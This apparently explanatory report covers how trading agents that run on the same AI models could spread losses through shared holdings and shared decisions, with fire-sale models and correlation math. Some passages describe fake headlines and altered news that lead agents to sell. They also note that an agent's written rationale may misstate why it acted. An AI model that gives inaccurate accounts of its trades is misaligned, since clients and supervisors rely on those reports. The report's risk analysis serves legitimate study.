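# Contagion among trading agents that share the same AI models

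## What trading agents are and how losses spread between them

A trading agent is software that decides on and places trades itself. Most newer agents make these decisions using a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Economists call the spread of losses from one investor to others contagion.

Suppose that 10,000 savers each own $4,000 of shares in the same small company and have an agent manage them. All the agents run on the same AI model and get their news from the same service. The service carries a false report that the company's accounts are under investigation. Each agent rates the shares as too risky and sells them all. Within minutes, $40 million of shares reach the market, even though no agent has seen what the others are doing and no saver owes another money.

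Experiments make the selling step plausible. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave a share position to three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and showed them a fake headline. All three sold the whole position. They did so again when shown the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Human investors also fell for that release, but agents may differ from them in timing. In the simulated market that Wang and Saxena built, all the agents' orders arrived within a single decision cycle.

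### From input to order

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent's work into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the market's response feeding into the next decision. The agent first collects prices, news, company reports, the client's instructions and the contents of the account. It retrieves what it stored on earlier days, such as a view of a company or the reason for a purchase. The language model uses all this to produce a judgement and a proposed trade. The proposal then goes through a check, often a fixed rule that caps the size of a position. Another common check is a risk overlay, which automatically cuts risky holdings when volatility or losses pass a limit. If the proposal passes, the software sends an order to the broker, records the result and begins again.

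*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows an invented trade through this loop. On day 1, an altered headline about an upgrade of the chip-maker NVIDIA appears in an agent's news feed, and the agent records a favourable view of the company in its memory. On day 3 it orders 2,000 shares because of that view, and on day 5 it orders another 1,000. The second order also rests on the stored view, so a single bad input has produced two orders. On day 9 a loss prompts a review, which finds 2,800 shares on the broker's statement but 3,000 in the agent's own record.

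Agents that manage savings also divide the client's wealth between shares and cash. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models an agent that starts from a long-term proportion in shares, between 30% and 90% depending on the client, and then holds more or less than that. The agent changes this tilt only when the client talks to it, which clients do more often after large market moves, but it runs the risk check every day for every client.

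A treasury agent moves a household's, firm's or fund's cash between deposits, funds and other holdings. It runs the same loop, but the inputs are balances, bills due and interest rates, and the output is usually a transfer. If a firm has $2 million in the bank and a $400,000 payroll due on Friday, its agent might keep the payroll and a margin for surprises in the account and put the rest in a money market fund, which holds short-term debt. If the agent then picks up news of heavy losses at the bank, it may withdraw everything. The withdrawal first affects the bank, which has to find the cash, and it affects share prices only if the bank sells assets to raise it.

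Automated trading is decades old, and older algorithms could also sell together. But it is now harder to know in advance what the software will do. Ren and colleagues list three assumptions behind the existing rules for supervising algorithms: the logic is written down, so others can inspect it; the system's state is the firm's own book of positions, which staff reconcile every day; and a version that has passed its tests does the same thing on the same inputs until somebody deliberately replaces it.

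Language-model agents break all three. A rule such as "sell a tenth of the holding when the price closes 5% below its monthly average" lets anyone work out the order beforehand. An agent instead gives a written rationale, which may misstate why it acted. It keeps its own memory and may decide differently on identical inputs. The model provider, the company whose AI model the agent runs on, can also update the model while the agent is in use, changing the behaviour of every agent that runs on it.

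The line between old and new is less sharp in actual products, since a risk overlay is itself a fixed rule. The two differ more clearly in timing. Kohli's comparison includes a conventional robo-adviser, a program that manages portfolios by formula. It reviews each client once every 21 trading days on a staggered schedule, so thousands of clients may share a formula without all trading on the same day.

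### How many agents, and on whose models

The best figures over time on the use of trading agents come from the retail broker Robinhood. On 27 May 2026 it announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its platform (Robinhood, 2026). The Information put the number of accounts opened for agents at more than 70,000 by early July. In its second-quarter results of 29 July, Robinhood (2026) reported that nearly 100,000 customers had such accounts, holding over $100 million. By late September the number had passed 150,000, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). On the third-quarter earnings call, the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, put the amount held at more than $250 million, according to the Chinese transcript *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (金融界, 2026).

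Every number in that series comes from Robinhood, which has a product to promote, and covers only that broker. Even if the numbers are accurate, the sums are small. The $250 million is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers hold on the platform, and the opening case would require about a sixth of that $250 million to be in one small company's shares. But the money in these accounts more than doubled in three months.

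Roberts writes that agents on Robinhood were transacting nearly 30 million times a day in late September, but that number probably includes requests for prices and balances as well as orders. If they were all transactions, each account would be making about 200 a day, which is hard to believe of small savers. *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes the same number as operations.

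It is also unclear how much these agents trade without human approval. According to The Information, agents that customers connect themselves can trade without a human approving each transaction. For the agents that Robinhood has offered inside its own app since late September, 卜 reports that users must approve every trade by default, while Roberts describes approval as an option users can choose. The difference matters because if 10,000 people must each approve a sale, they will not all sell in the same minute.

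Surveys give much larger numbers, but for much looser uses of AI. Kohli cites an Investing.com survey of 938 American investors from March 2026, in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. Those figures are second-hand, and asking a chatbot about a share is very different from letting software sell it. Neither the broker's figures nor the survey's include treasury agents.

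The most direct evidence of concentration is again the list of models Robinhood offers. Users of its in-app agents choose among OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so two providers serve the whole product. Luna is free until the end of the year, which gives customers a reason to choose the same model. Luna is a newer release in the same line as the OpenAI model that sold in response to Wang and Saxena's fake headline.

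Broader figures on general AI use disagree. Kohli puts one provider's share of worldwide chatbot usage at 80.5% in September 2026, citing the web analytics company Statcounter. But Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) describes that series as the share of clicks from chatbots through to other websites. Statcounter (2026) gives a fuller breakdown for March. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb of visits to the chatbots themselves, which show a much less lopsided market. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits fell from about 76% to about 53% in a year.

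The usual source for LLM market shares among firms is the venture capital company Menlo Ventures. Menlo Ventures (2025) gives shares for mid-2025, and Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* reports the company's figures for the full year.

| What the figure measures | Date | Largest | Next | Third | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks from chatbots to websites | March 2026 | ChatGPT 78.2% | Gemini 8.7% | Perplexity 7.1% | Statcounter |
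| Visits to the seven largest chatbots | October 2026 | ChatGPT 56.6% | Gemini 24.7% | Claude 11.7% | Similarweb, in Momentic |
| Firms' use of models in production | Mid-2025 | Anthropic 32% | OpenAI 25% | Google 20% | Menlo Ventures |
| Firms' use of models | 2025 | Anthropic 40% | OpenAI 27% | Google 21% | Menlo Ventures, in Aigazine |

The evidence on which models firms use is thin. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) traces the mid-2025 numbers to a survey of 150 technical decision-makers and notes that Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic, which ranked first. Menlo's mid-2025 report also defines share as production use, whereas Kohli reads the 2025 total of 88% for three providers as spending. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, a16z, puts OpenAI first with about 56%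 of what firms spend and has Anthropic's models in production at 44% of firms.

These differences carry over into the risk models that use the market shares. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds the squares of the market shares. It equals 1 when one provider has the whole market and 0.25 when four split it evenly. Kohli's figure is 0.66 for consumers and about 0.28 for firms. The October estimates of chatbot visits give about 0.40. Both surveys of firms and both measures of consumer use show that a few companies supply most of the market, but nobody has published shares weighted by the money that agents control, which would matter most.

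### Three ways to lose together

Losses can spread between investors because they lend to each other. If a hedge fund collapses owing a bank $100 million, the bank loses money even if it owned none of the fund's assets. Tracing these losses requires knowing who owes what to whom.

Losses can spread between parties that have no contract with each other if they hold the same assets. When a fund sells shares in a hurry, it pushes the price down, and everyone else's holdings of those shares immediately lose value. Economists call forced selling at prices depressed by the selling itself a fire sale. Kohli gives the example of August 2007, when quantitative equity funds with similar positions cut them at the same time.

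Common decisions can link investors who hold different assets. For example, two savers might own shares in different banks. If their agents processed the same article with the same model and both rated banks as unsafe, both would sell. In October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of equities under portfolio insurance, which used formulas that sold as prices fell, so separate institutions sold at the same time. This differs from herding, in which investors copy what they see others do, because agents that react alike to the same information need not observe each other.

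The opening case involves both common holdings and common decisions, which are the subject from here on. Lending comes up only where borrowed money forces an owner to sell.

The damage from selling depends first on price impact, which is how far the price moves for a given amount bought or sold. Kohli uses a square-root rule, in which the price falls by roughly the share's usual daily movement times the square root of the amount sold, with that amount measured in days of normal trading. If the small company's shares trade $40 million a day and typically move 4%, and the rule's constant is set at one, the savers' $40 million sale lowers the price by 4%, from $50 to $48. A sale a quarter as large would cause half that fall. In simpler models, the fall is proportional to the sale.

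Leverage, which is assets divided by the investor's own capital, can turn the fall into more selling. An investor with $10,000 of the shares, half of them bought with borrowed money, has leverage of 2. After the 4% fall, the shares are worth $9,600 and the investor's own capital is $4,600, so leverage has risen to about 2.09. Getting back to 2 means selling another $400 of shares. Such borrowing is common among small investors. Robinhood's customers owed a record $21.6 billion in these loans at the end of June 2026, though the company does not report how much of that, if any, is in agents' accounts.

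Since the report about the accounts was false, the share is still worth $50. This is its fundamental value, and the $2 gap between it and the price is mispricing. Nobody can observe fundamental value directly in a real market, which is one reason researchers use agent-based models. These simulate many individual traders whose orders set the price. An "agent" here is any simulated trader, including one that follows a single fixed rule. Kohli's model simulates 20 shares, draws their fundamental returns from S&P 500 data for 1990 to 2022, and records how far the agents' trades push prices away from fundamental value. Without agents the gap is zero, so the model can separate their effect from that of ordinary bad news, as far as its assumptions about their behaviour hold.

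Researchers disagree about where the danger from such agents lies, and they hold four main views. The first is that shared models create a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. The second is that the danger comes more from shared selling rules, such as risk overlays, than from shared models. The third is that agents run, meaning they sell or withdraw early, because they expect others to run. The fourth is that capable agents steady the market by trading against mispricing.

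## How forced selling spreads through common holdings

Economists have modeled fire sales mostly for banks. The model in *Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2011; final version in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, 2015) starts from what each bank owns, how it reacts to a loss, and how far prices fall when it sells. The method works for any investor with debts. The paper compares its banks to leveraged exchange-traded funds, which borrow to multiply the return on an index and must trade at the close of each day to return to a fixed leverage ratio.

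### From a loss to a sale

The chain begins with a shock, a fall in the price of an asset the banks own. The loss raises a bank's leverage, so the bank sells assets and repays debt until leverage is back at its target. It has to sell an amount equal to the loss multiplied by its ratio of debt to equity, which is leverage minus one. If a bank with €9 of debt and €1 of equity loses €0.10, it must sell €0.90 of assets.

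The bank reduces all its holdings in the same proportion. If its portfolio is 10% cash, 20% shares and 70% mortgage securities, then to shrink by €10 it uses €1 of cash and sells €2 of shares and €7 of mortgage securities. These sales lower prices in proportion to the amount sold. Every other bank with the same shares or mortgage securities then loses money, even if it never owned the asset that fell first.

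Greenwood and colleagues add up these knock-on losses, leave out the original one, and divide by the banks' combined equity. They call the result aggregate vulnerability:

AV = Σₙ (aₙ ÷ E) × bₙ × rₙ × cₙ

The sum runs over all the banks, and E is their combined equity. For bank n, aₙ is its assets, bₙ its debt divided by its equity, and rₙ the percentage its assets lose in the shock. The last term, cₙ, is its connectedness, the total loss to all the banks when bank n sells €1 of its portfolio. It equals Σₖ mₙₖ × lₖ × sₖ, where mₙₖ is the share of asset k in the bank's portfolio, lₖ is the fall in that asset's price per euro sold, and sₖ is the banks' total holdings of it.

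Each bank's contribution to the total is a product of several terms, so a huge bank that loses nothing in the shock adds nothing. In the European data, HSBC was the largest bank but was not among the top ten contributors, while the much smaller Bankia came sixth. Splitting a bank into ten smaller ones with the same portfolio and leverage leaves the total unchanged, because together they sell what the one bank would have sold. By the same reasoning, thousands of small accounts with the same portfolio and leverage do as much damage as one fund of their combined size.

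Greenwood and colleagues applied the formula to the 90 largest banks in the European Union, whose holdings the European Banking Authority published in July 2011. Their shock, a 50% write-off of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt, cost the banks €381 billion directly, or 40.1% of their combined equity. One round of forced selling then cost another 245% of that equity.

The 245% figure depends heavily on what banks can sell. The calculation assumes that they sell loans and mortgages as readily as bonds, and that €10 billion of sales lowers the price of any asset by 0.1%. If they sell only government bonds, the knock-on loss is 23%. Share prices support the estimates only modestly. Across 49 listed banks, the estimated knock-on losses explained 9% of the variation in share returns between the start of 2010 and September 2011. Direct and knock-on losses together explained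 14%.

Owning the same assets is not always dangerous for investors. An earlier draft by Greenwood and colleagues compares two banks with separate portfolios and two with identical ones. Suppose each bank has €100 of assets and keeps its debts at four times its equity, and asset X falls 2% while asset Y does not move. If one bank owns all of X, it loses €2 and sells €8 of X. If each bank owns half of X and half of Y, they sell €4 of X and €4 of Y between them.

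Suppose that X is hard to sell, so that each €1 sold lowers its price by 0.03%, against 0.01% for Y. The knock-on loss is then €0.24 with separate portfolios and €0.16 with identical ones. If Y is hard to sell instead, the loss is only €0.08 with separate portfolios but still €0.16 with identical ones, because identical portfolios lead the banks to sell Y, which had nothing wrong with it. Similarly, when Greenwood and colleagues merged the 20 most exposed banks in the European data with the six that had no exposure, knock-on losses rose by 20% of combined equity.

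### When a cascade dies out

Greenwood and colleagues stop after one round of sales. But the price fall from that round is a new loss, which forces another round.

Suppose ten identical funds each hold $100 million of the same asset, financed with $20 million of equity and $80 million of debt, so each has leverage of 5. Each $1 million sold lowers the price by 0.01%. If the price falls 2%, each fund has $98 million of assets and $18 million of equity. To bring its leverage back to 5, each fund must cut its assets to $90 million, so it sells $8 million. Together the ten funds sell $80 million, which lowers the price by another 0.8%.

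The loop gain is the second fall divided by the first, here 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4. Each fall is 0.4 times the one before, so the next two are 0.32% and 0.128%. The total fall is 2% ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 3.3%. For identical funds, the loop gain equals the number of funds × (leverage − 1) × each fund's holding × the price impact, which here is 10 × 4 × 100 × 0.01% = 0.4.

This sum uses a holding of $100 million per fund in every round. Holdings actually shrink as the funds sell and the price drops, so later rounds are smaller than calculated here.

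| Funds | Loop gain | Total fall if holdings stay at $100 million | Total fall if holdings shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 25 | 1.0 | No limit | 9.8% |

With 25 funds, the loop gain is 1, so every round in the simple sum is as large as the one before and the cascade never ends. If the calculation accounts for holdings shrinking as funds sell, the fall stops at about 10%. By then each fund has lost about two-fifths of its equity, compared with a tenth from the original 2% dip. Ten funds would also have a loop gain of 1 if the market were two and a half times thinner. These figures leave out outside buyers who step in when the price looks cheap.

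With many assets and many different investors, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that turns one round of losses into the next replaces the simple product as the loop gain. This eigenvalue depends on the whole network of who holds what.

### Selling only at the limit

Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, model an institution that sells nothing until its leverage breaches a limit, then sells enough to get back to the limit or slightly below it. They find it implausible that funds would sell on every bad day to return to a leverage target. The evidence for such targets comes from quarterly balance sheets, and they see no clear reason for a bank to sell at bad prices within days just to hit one.

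If the ten funds instead sell only when their leverage exceeds 6, a 4% fall in prices takes each one exactly to the limit, with $96 million of assets and $16 million of equity. The 2% fall that made each fund sell $8 million under the leverage target of 5 now triggers no sales. After a 5% fall, each fund sells $5 million, compared with $20 million under the target. But beyond the limit, each further $1 million of losses forces a fund to sell $5 million of assets, compared with $4 million under the target. The loop gain is therefore zero for falls of up to 4% and about 0.5 for larger falls.

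Cont and Schaanning also change how they measure the links between investors. Owning the same asset matters a lot if it is hard to sell and hardly at all if the market can absorb billions. Their measure, liquidity-weighted overlap, multiplies two investors' holdings of each asset, divides by the asset's market depth, and adds up the results:

Ωᵢⱼ = Σₖ (holding of k by i × holding of k by j) ÷ depth of k

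Market depth is the amount sold divided by the price fall it causes. In the ten-fund example it is $1 million ÷ 0.01%, or $10 billion. Two funds with $100 million each of that asset have an overlap of $1 million. If one of them sells 8% of its holding, the other loses 8% of $1 million, or $80,000. In general, investor i's loss is the sum over all sellers j of Ωᵢⱼ × the fraction of its portfolio that j sells. (This leaves out any extra loss on what investor i is itself selling.)

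Market depth varies greatly between assets. Cont and Schaanning estimate that selling €10 billion over four weeks lowers the price of US government bonds by about 0.002% and that of Portuguese government bonds by 0.58%. Greenwood and colleagues had used 0.1% for every asset.

Cont and Schaanning ran their model on the same 90 banks, with a leverage limit of 33, and let the banks sell only bonds and similar securities. In one scenario they imposed losses of up to 20% on Spanish mortgages and commercial property loans. Small losses caused almost no forced selling, but past a tipping point of a few per cent, sales spread quickly. Across their scenarios, fire sales cost the banks 20–40% of their combined equity.

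Some losses fell on banks that had lent little in Spain. HSBC held less than €0.5 billion of Spanish property loans, so a 5.5% loss on them cost it about €25 million directly. But it lost another €2.73 billion because it owned securities that other banks were selling. Many pairs of banks had no securities in common, but even those pairs were linked indirectly through another bank that shared holdings with both.

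They also ran leverage targeting through repeated rounds on the same data. Losses exceeded 30% of equity for every shock, almost regardless of its size. Banks regularly take small losses without a fire sale, so this result counts against the targeting rule and is a reason to distrust the 245% as well. The threshold model is still sensitive to market depth, though. After a large shock, banks lose 10–15% of their equity through fire sales if markets are deep, but all of them fail if markets are thin.

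### Scoring the links

A supervisor could score each bank from the overlaps alone, without simulating every scenario. *Monitoring Indirect Contagion* (Cont and Schaanning, 2018) proposes two such scores. A bank's Endogenous Risk Index is its entry in the principal eigenvector of the overlap matrix, so it is high if the bank overlaps heavily with banks whose own scores are high. The Indirect Contagion Index uses the same calculation after removing each bank's overlap with itself, so it reflects only the losses that pass between banks. A bank with a huge position in a thin market that no other bank is in can score high on the first index, because its own selling would cause it large losses, but it scores low on the second.

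Cont and Schaanning tested the Endogenous Risk Index on 51 European banks, using holdings from 2016. The index explained 73% of the variation in simulated fire-sale losses, or 59% if the banks chose their sales to minimise their own losses. Size and the index together explained 86%. A measure that compares the proportions of assets in two portfolios, ignoring the portfolios' size and how easily the assets sell, explained 9%.

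The index and the losses are calculated from the same overlaps, so the test shows that the index is a good shortcut to the simulation. It does not show whether real losses would follow the same pattern. Still, the overlaps may help in choosing which shocks to test. Schaanning and Cont, in *Measuring systemic risk*, compared the official 2016 European stress scenario with the worst case for contagion and found that the official scenario did not precisely target the weak points in banks' holdings.

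### If large sales move prices less than proportionally

These models assume that the price falls in proportion to the amount sold, which makes the loop gain a fixed number. Under Kohli's square-root rule, the loop gain is instead high for small shocks and falls as the cascade grows.

Suppose that selling $80 million still lowers the price by 0.8%, and that the market treats all the funds' sales as one growing order. The funds return to their target after every loss, as in the first example, and holdings stay fixed. After the 2% shock, the total fall is 3.0% with ten funds and 3.7% with 25. Under the proportional rule, the fall was 3.3% with ten funds and had no limit with 25. After a shock of only 0.1%, the total fall with ten funds is 0.5%, larger than the 0.17% under the proportional rule.

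So the square-root rule prevents a runaway cascade however many funds there are, but it makes small shocks grow by a larger factor, so it matters more whether funds respond to small losses at all. The result also depends on counting the sales from all rounds as one order. If the market recovers between rounds and each round counts as a new order, the ten funds' cascade settles into repeated falls of 0.32%, which shrink only as the funds' holdings run down.

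Cont and Schaanning rejected the square-root rule. By their calculation, it implies that a sale moves the price equally far whether it takes a day or a month. Under their proportional rule, a sale spread over 20 trading days moves the price less than a quarter as far as the same sale in one day. The difference matters for trading agents because their orders may all arrive at once, as they did in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and selling faster moves the price further only under the proportional rule.

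### August 2007

Contagion through common holdings caused losses at quantitative equity funds in August 2007. Many of these funds were market-neutral, meaning they used formulas to rate shares, then bought the cheap ones and bet against the expensive ones so that general market moves would roughly cancel out. From 6 to 9 August, some of the most successful hedge funds of this kind reported record losses.

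Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large quantitative funds sold off a portfolio very quickly. They think the seller was probably a fund with several strategies or a bank's own trading desk, and that it may have been meeting a margin call, a lender's demand for more collateral. In their account, the selling moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then cut their positions too. Khandani and Lo call this a hypothesis. They inferred it from hedge-fund returns and a simulation of a typical strategy, and did not observe the trades of particular funds.

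Transaction records in a follow-up paper by Khandani and Lo (2011) are consistent with this account. They show a first burst of selling on 1 August 2007, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. Both began with financial shares. The paper's simulations of five common stock-picking strategies suggest that funds were already cutting positions based on these strategies in July and continued until the end of the year.

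The simple models leave out the fact that market depth can shrink while the selling is under way. Depth depends partly on market makers, traders who stand ready to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A simulated market-making strategy lost money that week, and Khandani and Lo conclude that market makers temporarily withdrew capital from 8 August, which reduced depth. In the ten-fund example, halving the depth doubles the loop gain from 0.4 to 0.8, so a cascade that would have died out quickly can become serious partway through.

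### Selling together without common holdings

In all these models, investors sell because they have lost money and have debts or limits to respect. A fund with no debt has leverage of 1, so the formula gives it no forced sales. Agents that run on the same AI model can still sell together without being forced to.

Suppose that ten funds have $100 million each and no debt. Five own only shares in a group of banks, and the other five own only shares in a group of insurers, so the two groups of funds have no holdings in common. All ten use agents built on the same model. The agents read an article about losses on office buildings, conclude that both banks and insurers are too risky, and each sell 8% of their fund's holding. Each group of funds sells $40 million, and if both markets are as deep as in the earlier example, both prices fall by 0.4%. Data on the funds' holdings and debts would not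 have revealed this risk, and unlike portfolio insurance in 1987, the agents have no written formula to consult.

In Cont and Schaanning's formula, an investor's loss equals its overlap with another investor multiplied by the fraction that the other sells. The fraction a bank sells follows from its balance sheet and leverage limit, while the fraction an agent sells also depends on its model, its instructions and the news. Suppose that each of the ten agents has a one-in-ten chance of selling everything on a given day. The average amount sold per day is $100 million whether or not they decide independently. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is one in ten billion. If they all follow a single decision, they sell a total of $1 billion one day in ten.

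To estimate the risk, a supervisor would have to measure how similarly agents react to news as well as how much their holdings overlap. It could give many agents the same news and record what fraction of its portfolio each would sell. Wang and Saxena's fake-headline test was a small version of this step. Multiplying those fractions by the liquidity-weighted overlaps gives the first-round loss for each investor. A useful measurement would need many kinds of news, because agents that react similarly to an accounting scandal may react differently to a rise in interest rates.

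## The case that shared models create a risk more agents cannot dilute

If one saver's agent misjudges a share's value, its order barely moves the price. If thousands of agents make unrelated mistakes, some buy when they should sell and others sell when they should buy, so most of the error cancels out. Adding agents cancels more of the error, but only while their mistakes are unrelated. Agents that run on the same few AI models may all make the same mistake, and then adding more of them does little to cancel it.

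### The official warnings

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, named shared AI models as a possible source of correlated trading. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk, potentially amplifying market volatility", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Says AI's Speed Presents Risks at Wide Scale* (2025). In November 2026 he argued that traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, so a shared flaw or a manipulated input could disrupt markets more widely, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

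Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, made the same point in a June speech, *Agents of change*. If agents "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers", she said, they "could amplify volatility in stress". Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) make the fullest official case in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system. They write that if institutions use agents built on a few underlying models, "the lack of diversity means that everyone has similar, correlated exposures". They add that institutions may all react abruptly if they discover at the same moment that their models are faulty.

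Officials often call this behaviour herding, although most of what they describe involves no copying. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden promised Parliament tests for "herding" that could amplify selloffs. A test for copying alone would miss the opening case.

These are warnings about what could happen. Breeden said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and Barr said in November that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Cecchetti and colleagues relied on reasoning when they judged that model uniformity worsens four of the five sources of systemic risk they consider, and they make no claim about the size of the effect. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed by the Fed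 named AI as a salient risk, but the worries it lists are cyberattacks, complex AI financing and a slowdown in AI earnings, rather than shared trading models.

Official opinion has also shifted quickly. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). In between, central banks began to gather evidence. *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market.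 BIS plans to compare them with fixed-rule agents and identify what makes their behaviour correlated.

### Why the risk has a floor

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this warning as a formula. One of them, Andrew Lo, also co-wrote the studies of August 2007. Their model splits each agent's order into two parts. The corrective part is the agent's usual response to the gap between fundamental value and price, and it pushes the price towards that value. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a news story.

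Suppose an agent buys, on average, one share for every dollar by which the price is too low. If a share worth $120 trades at $100 and the agent buys 25, then 20 of those shares are corrective and 5 are not. The agent may have had a sensible reason to buy the extra 5, but they matter if other agents have the same reason at the same time.

Let σ² be the variance of one agent's non-corrective order, which measures how widely it scatters around its average. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' non-corrective orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of N agents' orders contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each agent paired with each other agent. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

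Variance of average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. That remaining amount is the correlation floor.

A more intuitive version of the same result is the effective number of agents, meaning how many independent agents would produce the same variance. The average of n independent orders has a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the formula above and solving for n gives:

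Effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of agents is 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, so even a million agents would count as about 3.3.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
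| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.01 is negligible for ten agents, but it makes 1,000 agents behave like 91 independent ones. When each of 1,000 agents places non-corrective orders with a standard deviation of $1,000, their combined order has a standard deviation of about $32,000 if the orders are independent and $548,000 if their correlation is 0.3.

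Whether $548,000 matters depends on market depth, and Ross and colleagues make an optimistic assumption about it. In their model, the price responds to the average order, so a market with twice as many agents can absorb twice as much trading. If new agents do not add depth, the price responds to the total order instead, and the effect of a given correlation rises in proportion to the number of agents.

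Corrective trading limits how far prices stray from fundamental value. Suppose that value is constant, corrective orders close a fraction k of the gap between price and value each round, and the non-corrective orders in one round are unrelated to those in the next. The variance of the gap then settles at the variance of the average non-corrective order divided by k(2 − k). If the average non-corrective order moves the price with a standard deviation of $0.55 a round, the gap has a standard deviation of about $0.63 when k is 0.5 and $1.26 when k is 0.1.

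An error that persists, such as a false story that stays in the news, can do more damage than a series of unrelated errors of the same size. If a shared misreading pushes the price down by $2 every round and corrective orders close a tenth of the gap between price and value, the price settles $20 below value, where the $2 correction each round offsets the push.

### What mixing providers removes

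Spreading agents over several model providers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Ross and colleagues divide the non-corrective order into a part shared by all agents on the same provider's models, a part shared by the whole population, and a part specific to each agent. The provider-specific parts are unrelated across providers, so they partly cancel when agents use different ones. The population-wide part does not cancel, because every agent has it.

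Suppose that σ² is 1, of which 0.2 is specific to the provider, 0.1 is common to everyone and 0.7 is the agent's own. If all agents use one provider, the correlation is 0.3 and the effective number cannot exceed 3.3. If the agents are spread evenly over four providers, the provider-specific part of the floor falls to 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05, so the floor is 0.15 and the effective number is at most 6.7. Adding more providers cannot lower the floor below 0.1 or raise the effective number above 10.

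When providers have unequal market shares, the provider-specific part is multiplied by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If that index is 0.40, as estimated from October's chatbot visits, the floor in this example would be 0.18 and the effective number at most 5.6.

The population-wide part can come from the news that all agents read or from the state of their accounts. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, it comes mostly from identical starting portfolios, because the agents run out of cash or shares at similar moments whichever model they use. It must also include anything that models from different companies have learned in common. If they share a lot, spreading agents across providers gives less protection than you would expect from the number of companies.

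### How alike are models from different companies?

To measure this, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 invented trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the orders. For each model, they estimated the usual response to the price gap, subtracted it, and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

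Pairs of more capable models had more similar non-corrective orders. Ross and colleagues measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. On both measures, a pair's average capability predicted its correlation (p ≤ 0.001), while having the same provider did not (p = 0.28 and 0.39). Capability and provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs with MMLU-Pro and 47.5% with the Arena ranking.

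Ross and colleagues put the variance of a single model's non-corrective orders at 0.021 and the floor for a large mixed group at 0.010. Dividing the floor by the single-model variance gives a correlation of about 0.48. At that correlation, the seven models reduce variance only as much as about 1.8 independent ones would, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.1. They conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures.

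That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and analyzes seven of them. Whichever model was left out, only three pairs come from the same company, which is too few to show that the provider does not matter. The 21 pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in six of them. One unusual model could therefore produce much of the pattern. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B is a candidate, since it scores 35% on MMLU-Pro while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 88%.

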